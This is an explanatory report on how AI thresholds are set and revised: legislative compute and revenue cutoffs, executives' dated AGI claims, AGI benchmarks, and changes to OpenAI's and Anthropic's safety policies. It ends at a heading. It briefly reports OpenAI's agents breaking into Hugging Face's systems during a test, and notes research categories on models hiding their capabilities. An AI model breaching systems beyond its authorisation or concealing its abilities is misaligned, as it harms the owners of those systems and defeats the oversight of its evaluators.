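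People can agree that a threshold is out of date and still disagree about where to set it. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, a European company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer have to notify anyone. That would suit the two governments, but someone mainly worried about dangerous capabilities might prefer to keep the lower threshold and add tests of what models can do. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change. The dispute became more pressing on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself.

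Members of Congress have quickly changed their proposed thresholds. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill covering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems, putting laws like New York's at risk. The sponsors called it a starting point, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

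Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July with different thresholds. The revenue threshold for a "large" developer fell to $50 million over three years, but the developer also had to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer needed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. It would have to let a licensed outside body assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

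The July version covers some companies that the June draft would have missed and drops others. The June draft would not have covered a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research and sold almost nothing, however powerful its models were. The July bill would cover that laboratory once its three-year revenue passed $50 million, but would no longer cover a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and modest development costs. The published texts don't show who asked for this change. It could have come from safety advocates worried about secretive laboratories, from smaller companies that sell products, or from the drafters themselves.

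The White House changed its plans under more visible pressure. In May 2026 Trump rejected an order on advanced AI hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the order he signed on 2 June a "scaled-back version". The signed order asks companies to give the government early access to their strongest models for 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The reports don't establish that Sacks asked for that cut.

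Groups that want tighter rules lobby as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* takes some credit for keeping an AI assessment provision in the defence act while the House and Senate negotiated the final text, and lists the steering committee on advanced AI as another win. Not all of these groups back the strictest proposal. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach" than their ban.

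### What a drafting record can prove

Successive drafts of a bill show what changed and roughly when, but seldom who wanted the change. Hochul's memo is unusually good evidence because she put her condition in writing before lawmakers met it. It establishes that the governor, and not only the legislature, changed New York's threshold, but not what led her to want the change.

Lobbying disclosures typically show who paid whom, how much, and on which bill, but not what wording the client wanted. A company that spent $500,000 lobbying on the RAISE Act might have asked for a higher threshold, a lower fine or a clearer definition, and might have got none of them. Formal submissions are more useful because they contain proposed wording that a reader can compare with the final law.

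Matching wording can show where a sentence in a law came from without showing why lawmakers chose it. Much of New York's final text matches California's because New York's lawmakers copied it. Any company that had praised California's law would therefore find its preferred wording in New York's act, whether or not its lobbyists had spoken to anyone in Albany.

Advocacy groups and lobbying firms have reason to exaggerate their influence, because they need donors and clients to believe that they make a difference. A company that obtains a weaker rule usually has reason to keep quiet about it. The strongest case for influence would combine a dated request for specific words, a later draft containing them, the absence of another good reason for the change, and an account from someone in the negotiations. The RAISE record includes the later draft, a reporter's account of industry pressure, and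 a competing reason for the change. Companies therefore probably influenced the outcome, but the size of their influence is unknown.

### The classified test and the new name

The June 2026 order on early access uses classified tests, not compute, to identify "covered frontier models". Agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic intelligence, had 60 days to create the tests. The NSA has the final say on which models qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

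Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of counting operations. An efficient model can't avoid the threshold just because its training took few operations, and companies can't easily tune a model to fail a test they haven't seen. However, outsiders can't tell where the threshold is, whether it has moved or whether two companies face the same one. A developer can work out from its own records whether California's law applies to it, but under a testing threshold it depends on an agency for the answer.

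The secrecy matters less because the framework is not compulsory. The order makes participation voluntary and rules out any requirement for a licence or advance approval, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out. Brockman said that the government had examined Astra before its release and had not asked for changes. This is weak evidence that Astra is safe, because the order did not require the government's approval for the release.

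On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers everything the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, which is any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a spam filter. The order thus extended a term for machines that surpass the best human minds to nearly all AI, much as Wisconsin renamed its lowest test levels without changing what the pupils could do.

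The order did not immediately change any legal threshold, because existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and scope, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Inside the Suits (2026) calculated the due date as 28 November in *The government stops saying AI*. The adviser may also propose changes to the statutory definition of AI, which could have wide effects. For instance, the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same statute, so an amendment there could change which systems the bill covers without changing its compute threshold.

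Trump's stated reasons were about image. A week before the order, he told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Sanders had announced his ban on superintelligence less than three weeks before that speech. The new name makes such a ban harder to explain, because in the government's vocabulary it would now seem to outlaw all AI. There is no evidence that Trump chose the name for that purpose, and his liking for the word is enough to explain the choice.

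The government has not adopted the name consistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments in December. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that has reached superintelligence or is close to it. If he is right, the president and Congress would apply different thresholds to the same term, and readers would need to know which branch wrote a federal document to understand what the term means there.

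## Public claims that AGI has arrived, set against dates and test results

An executive can tell an interviewer that AGI has arrived without defining it or having anyone verify the claim. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called AGI a marketing term, and the company's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Because such remarks are dated, outsiders can compare them with what each company wanted at the time and with how well its models performed.

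### How Altman's description changed

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the company was starting to turn its attention to superintelligence, according to TIME. The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* reported that he predicted AI agents might start to "materially change the output of companies" that year. Two weeks later, after hints from OpenAI staff started rumours that the company already had AGI, Altman told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

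In August, CNBC asked Altman about AGI in connection with GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, and he replied that it was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, wrote that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud", with small improvements where many people had expected a breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also changed his tone. In April he had predicted AGI within three to five years, but by the summer he was urging the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

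Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman wanted to avoid regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. But an executive might also be less keen to talk about AGI after a disappointing model, or during a tense negotiation with Microsoft over a clause that depended on the term. All of this was happening in August 2025, so Altman's remark fits every explanation.

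On 28 October 2025, the day of the new Microsoft agreement, Altman said he would rather aim for an automated AI researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In December he told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and had not changed the world much yet. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as adding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he would define as a system that is better at being a national president, a chief executive or the head of a large laboratory than any person, even one using AI.

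In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He also said AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The Forbes remark could have been expensive for Microsoft if it had counted as a declaration under the October terms, but OpenAI does not appear to have made a formal declaration.

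The statements got bolder after April 2026, when the payments stopped depending on AGI. In July Altman said on another podcast, "We are now in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to control or predict. ABC News used the quotation as the headline of *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026). The following month OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, argued in an interview that society might have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) gives a summary.

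Altman went back to dismissing the term. In an interview that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here or at least close. Information Age reports that when the interviewer asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he answered, "I don't think it matters". According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said at a preview for important customers that he expected OpenAI's next model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

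### Nadella, Hassabis and Legg

Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the opposite interest, because Microsoft's rights depended on AGI not having arrived. In February 2025 he dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as benchmark hacking and proposed economic growth of around 10% a year as the measure instead. Statisticians can check that, unlike the Charter's definition. But the world economy grows at roughly 3% a year, so his measure would also have put AGI a long way off. Late in 2025, Windows Central described him as easing off the race to AGI and emphasising practical results.

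Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told reporters by August 2025 that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, Goldman reports. Google competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, but it has no known contract that pays out or ends when someone reaches AGI. Hassabis also said that society was not ready for AGI. This is an unusual thing for someone selling AI to say, although warnings about a product's power can also advertise it.

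His co-founder Shane Legg helped popularise the term in the early 2000s with the researchers Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss. In Voss's account, which Goldman reports, they meant AI that could learn to do any mental work as dependably as a competent person. In 2011 Legg made forecasts centred on the second half of the 2020s, and in October 2023 he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028. He made the 2011 forecasts before Google bought DeepMind and before anyone had signed a contract about AGI, so the money that came later can't explain them.

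| Date | Speaker | Remark about AGI | What the speaker had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI knows how to build it | A declaration could have cut off Microsoft's licence to new systems |
| February 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | Self-awarded milestones are "nonsensical benchmark hacking" | Microsoft's licence and its share of OpenAI's sales |
| By August 2025 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The world is "on the cusp" | Competition for customers and staff |
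| August 2025 | Altman | "Not a super useful term" | GPT-5's poor reception and talks with Microsoft |
| December 2025 | Altman | It "kinda went whooshing by" | A verified declaration would have ended payments to Microsoft |
| Early 2026 | Altman | OpenAI has "basically" built it, in a spiritual sense | The same payments |
| 1 September 2026 | Altman | "Irrelevant marketing term" | A model about to launch and a planned share sale |
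| 3 September 2026 | Brockman, OpenAI | "Welcome to the AGI era" | The launch and the share sale |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang, Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | Sales of the chips that AI companies use |

The last column is never empty because the head of an AI company always has something at stake, so the table would look just as suspicious if everyone in it were sincere. The table is also selective. Altman gives many interviews and journalists repeat the striking lines, so a longer list of his ordinary remarks might show that his view is fairly stable but carelessly phrased.

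The dates are still evidence against the simplest financial explanation, that OpenAI's leaders talked up AGI whenever a declaration would pay. If that were so, their strongest claims should have come between October 2025 and April 2026, when verification would have ended the revenue share. Altman made two bold remarks in that period, but he withdrew one, and OpenAI made no formal claim. The firmest claims came after April, when a declaration was worth nothing under the contract. Possible reasons are that OpenAI could now use the word without starting a fight with Microsoft, or that the models had improved.

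### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026, initially to a limited set of organisations. It had delayed the release to add safeguards after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest "by far" and the first to use more than 100,000 graphics processors for pretraining. Earlier models also played a significant part in supervising the training, which OpenAI had not tried before.

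Astra's main new ability was computer use, which means it can look at a screen and operate a program as a person would. OpenAI's examples included filling in a draft tax return and laying out a circuit board. Most business software otherwise needs special code, called a connector, before an AI model can work with it. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying that people had been "bottlenecked" by writing connectors.

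Brockman raised AGI at a press briefing before the release, saying it remained a "gray, fuzzy thing" and had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once expected. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people looking back in a few years might pick this model as the one that marked AGI's arrival. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

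Someone at a briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Altman had also used "spiritual" to take back his remark to Forbes. The qualification was useful then because a literal claim could have started a dispute over Microsoft's payments. By September the payments no longer depended on AGI, yet Brockman still avoided a literal claim, so legal caution about Microsoft can't be the whole explanation. A formal declaration would also have given people a reason to check Astra against the Charter, and it might have worried lawyers preparing a prospectus.

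OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a new generation of intelligence" and "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but does not say that it is AGI. NDTV noted that the official documents concentrated on abilities and safety. Headlines went further. The Next Web reported that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", and Franzen wrote that the company said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI as the Charter defines it. OpenAI got the publicity of declaring AGI without publishing a claim that it could be held to.

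### Timing and the innocent explanation

The briefing took place 129 days after the Microsoft payments stopped depending on AGI and about three months after OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. Tech Trenches, an opinion newsletter scornful of the launch, counted the days and noted OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March, but concedes that the dates are "a sequence, not a motive".

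That concession matters because OpenAI releases models often. Any strong model it launched between May 2026 and its listing would have come after the contract change and before the share sale. Suppose a company that honestly believed in its model would make a claim like Brockman's 60% of the time, and one mainly promoting its shares would do so 80% of the time. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the claim would raise the probability of the second only to 57%.

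GPT-6 Astra was also a real improvement on earlier models. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs one of the best-known tests of general reasoning, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argued that journalists should report this as independent confirmation of a genuine jump. OpenAI also published two proofs about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 240 of each other, and Astra helped lower that number to 186.

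Brockman's earlier statements give his claim some support. At the Musk trial, he said OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI because its models were smart but not "fully connected to the world". Astra's ability to operate ordinary software supplies much of that connection. Someone who held the view he gave in court could sincerely have concluded by September that OpenAI had reached AGI. In the spring, he also told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that much better ones would come within the year.

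However, Brockman did not say which threshold Astra had passed, or how it met the Charter's definition or any other, so his claim could be honest and still be impossible to check.

### Four attempts to measure AGI

In 2023, Google DeepMind staff, including Legg, proposed a scale to replace arguments like this with a score. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues) ranks a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. An "expert" one would match the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" the top 1%. The paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals on the lowest rung, "emerging" AGI, so by its own labels a kind of AGI already existed in 2023. The paper included no list of tasks or tests, so two people could use the same scale and still disagree about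 where a model belonged.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities drawn from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory. Each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because they didn't learn from one conversation to the next.

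Equal weights make the sum simple, but other weights are possible. A model with perfect marks everywhere except long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, yet it could never become familiar with a new job. A manager might weight that ability at half the total. The definition also covers mental abilities rather than work, so a model could score 100% and fail the Charter's test, or pass that test with a lower score.

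ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is narrower. It puts a model into simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize also measures how many actions a player needs, because it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. About 500 members of the public set the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

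Astra scored 99.9%. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the leading models had scored about 1% six months earlier. In one set of runs, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting and 17.5% at its low one. The 99.9% came from a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long sessions. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting on that harness, so most of the gap between the two seems to come from memory. OpenAI's launch table put the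 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison of 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

In August, Nvidia had reported a score of 100% on the test's public games using Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scored about 30% by itself. Nvidia ran the model inside a harness, which is software built around a model. If a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 meant AGI, an older model with Nvidia's harness would have reached it a month before Astra. The Charter refers only to "systems" and doesn't specify whether the software around a model counts as part of one.

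When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Because ARC Prize first said this before anyone had a high score, it can't have invented the limit to deny that OpenAI had reached AGI.

### The work benchmark OpenAI left out

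GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the Charter's definition. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations and require the kind of work they produce, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the initial results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

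OpenAI published dozens of scores for Astra but none for GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) called this odd for a company hinting at AGI, and Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in the longer safety document either.

OpenAI gave no reason for omitting Astra's GDPval score. A bad result is possible but not an obvious explanation, because OpenAI had reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2, a much weaker model, matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Astra would presumably have passed 50% easily. Perhaps the score had stopped rising much and would have looked dull at a launch, or perhaps OpenAI had moved on to harder tests of office work, since it did publish several. The omission left Brockman's claim without the one number that readers could have compared with the Charter.

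Even a high GDPval score would not have shown that AGI had arrived. The test covers mostly desk work, and its tasks are single assignments with clear instructions. A model could win 90% of the comparisons and still be unable to hold any of the 44 jobs, which involve months of assignments and colleagues who change their minds.

The scores that OpenAI did publish support a narrower claim than "generational leap", Brockman's phrase for Astra.

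| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (office tasks) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

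Astra more than doubled its predecessor's result on office tasks and nearly tripled it in scientific computing. On the broadest measure in the table, an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, it scored 0.3 points above its predecessor and 4.5 below Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had already released. If that index is a guide to general ability and Astra counts as AGI, then Anthropic reached AGI first. Brockman's case is stronger if the test is computer use, the ability he stressed.

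### When sceptics raise the bar

Independent experts can also move a threshold. The research and advisory firm Forrester complained after the launch that they kept pushing AGI out towards superintelligence "instead of just calling it". Its main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived", Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". As Forrester pointed out, Marcus had helped to write the Hendrycks definition, but he steered the argument to ten requirements he had set out in a bet.

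Marcus made his ten-item bet in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He would lose if AI could do eight of the ten things by the end of 2027. An ordinary person can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, are things almost no one can do. Forrester is right that these are well beyond a competent adult.

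Marcus published the list nearly two years before Astra and bet money on it, so he didn't make his standard harder in response to the model. He can, however, fairly be criticised for having two definitions and choosing the harder one. Under the Hendrycks definition, he could have asked for Astra's score in each of the ten abilities, which would have given readers more information than a list of prizes.

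To its credit, Forrester judged Astra by criteria it had already published in August 2025. They were whether software could teach itself, collaborate and build its own tools. Astra wrote new programs mid-game to help itself play, which Forrester counted as tool-building. Astra only just passed on self-learning, because it lost what it had learned at the end of each session. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because of the same weakness. Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg".

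But Forrester's lowest stage of AGI only requires a system to work well in one domain under close supervision. That does not seem general, and good tax software supervised by a careful accountant might come close to meeting the standard. The firm also had a small interest in the answer, since it had forecast that this stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030 and used the post to promote the report containing that forecast.

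Chen, Belkin, Bergen and colleagues (2026) made the fullest case against the sceptics in a comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that people expect AI to be expert in everything and free of mistakes before calling it generally intelligent, but don't expect this of each other. They also argue that a machine need not think the way a human does. By the standards people apply to one another, they say, AI already has general intelligence. Among other evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (a different Bergen), in which judges held short text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a character, as the human 73% of the time.

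The argument is strong against anyone who treats a single silly error as proof that a system is not AGI. Toby Walsh comes close to this when he tells Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails, but most adults also fail at something a clever eight-year-old can do. The argument is weaker against people who care about work, because passing for human in a short chat is weak evidence that a system can run a payroll for a year. Aguilera Briones's finding that only a definition based purely on task performance supported the claim applies here too.

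Rebecca Johnson doubts that Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She may not intend this, but the same reasoning implies that nobody can say Astra isn't AGI either, and that no future system can qualify until people agree on a definition.

ARC Prize has changed its test twice as models improved, while keeping its definition of AGI. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on an early version in December 2024, some people asked whether AGI had arrived. The test's creator, François Chollet, gave what Fortune (2024) called an unequivocal no, because o3 still failed plenty of simple tasks. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Replacing a solved test is a legitimate part of that method, though an organisation that exists to run such tests has some reason not to declare the work finished.

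The method works only if each new test stays easy for people. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Few people could pass a test of either. If the next benchmark measures them, a model could fail it and still match an ordinary adult at everything, so the test would no longer measure the gap that ARC Prize set out to close.

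## Safety thresholds that AI companies write and revise themselves

In the week that Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the company formally declared that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed a different threshold, for "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. Brockman did not define AGI, but OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year earlier, and the company described its evidence that Astra met that definition. OpenAI issued the rating under its safety policy, a type of document that AI companies write and can revise themselves.

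### How a safety policy works

In a safety policy, a company lists a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model at that level could do, and promises certain safeguards once a model reaches that threshold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on a new model and compare the scores with marks set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as trials by outside experts. The group makes a "holistic judgment" rather than relying on the scores alone, then sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a deputy, who decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Proposals to change the thresholds go through the same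 process, so one person can decide both where a threshold lies and whether a model has reached it, unless the board steps in.

California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but OpenAI and Anthropic both address legal requirements in documents separate from their own safety frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) published one of these documents for California and the European Union in May, it called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

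The thresholds closest to AGI concern automated AI research, because a system that could do all the research at an AI company would do a great deal of skilled mental work. The table lists the main revisions to these thresholds, along with two other revisions by OpenAI and one change to Anthropic's promises.

| Threshold or promise | Earlier version | Later version | Stated reason | Model near the line |
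|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | December 2023: does AI research "fully autonomously" | April 2025: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Self-improvement is a separate risk that needs its own tests | None, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | December 2023: finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | April 2025: does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | None in the change log | None then; Astra 16 months later |
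| OpenAI, persuasion | December 2023: four levels of risk | April 2025: no threshold | Outside the definition of severe harm | o1, rated "medium" |
| Anthropic, AI research | Early 2026: could replace an entry-level researcher | July 2026: could replace the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Detailed tests cannot yet be fixed in advance | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, promise | May 2025: no training or release without adequate safeguards | February 2026: company plans, plus industry-wide advice it won't promise to follow alone | Less careful rivals could overtake a company that paused | Claude Opus 4.6 |

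### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), one example of fully autonomous research was finding and confirming a way to halve the computing needed for a task. OpenAI would have rated a system that did this once, without help, as Critical, and would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further.

The 2025 framework still equates Critical with "fully automated AI R&D" but tests for it differently. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation and says a fivefold speed-up would shorten such a step to four weeks. A system that found one efficiency gain by itself might now reach only the lower "High" level, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. The High level requires stronger security but does not require a halt.

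The speed test also gives a late warning. If OpenAI produced a new generation every four weeks and waited three months to be sure the pace would last, it would have three new generations before the test was met. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't say how to recognise such an agent. OpenAI says self-improvement is a distinct risk with distinct tests, which explains why it split up an older category called model autonomy but not why it raised the threshold.

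The cybersecurity threshold, by contrast, became easier to reach. The 2023 wording required a system to break into all software, which is nearly impossible, while the new wording requires it to break into "many" hardened systems. A second route to Critical, carrying out novel attacks from only a general goal, stayed the same. None of the twelve entries in the 2025 change log mentions the new wording, although OpenAI later relied partly on it to classify its most important model.

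Comparing versions of a policy shows what changed and when, but not who wanted the change. In 2023 OpenAI required staff who proposed a change to submit a written case that included the evidence for and against it. Those cases would show whether evidence or convenience drove a revision, but OpenAI promised only to share them inside the company, with some redactions.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework got the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found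 this unconvincing and pointed out that the old Critical level described a model able to make almost anyone act against their own interest. Such a model could presumably do severe harm.

Dropping persuasion did not lift a restriction on any existing model. OpenAI had rated o1 "medium" for persuasion in late 2024, and models rated medium could be released. But the change removed a possible obstacle for later models. OpenAI published the criteria that excluded persuasion in the same document that dropped it, so they are not an independent check on the decision. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared among the risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote for regulators. This is probably because the EU's code of practice covers it.

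Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" levels and added research categories, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no part in its decisions. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its test results, at intervals it would choose. In a less noticed change, it promised outside testing in 2025 only where it judged that a release warranted this and where testing was "available and feasible".

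### Anthropic's higher threshold and softer promise

Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

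Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, it says, the less careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, but any company could use it at any time, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic kept some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are following the same rules.

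Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but noted that it had always kept the right to revise them, including when rivals made no similar promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research centre, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. No outsider could refuse Anthropic's amendment, whereas Microsoft could have refused to amend its contract with OpenAI.

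The threshold for automated research rose in the same period. In February 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher. By July, it was asking whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether the pace of AI progress had doubled for reasons plausibly linked to automation.

In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency gains normally multiply to a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubled progress means about an 81-fold improvement, or two years' worth (9 × 9). A 40-fold improvement would be about 1.7 years' worth and would miss the threshold, even if AI had caused the entire speed-up. The company also has to decide how much of any acceleration came from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

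Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is still lower than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. If automation tripled the pace at both companies, Anthropic would have to declare its threshold crossed, while OpenAI would not under its speed test alone. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter duties "may be sensible", and the entry-level test had been roughly that kind of threshold.

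### Sixteen employees and one question

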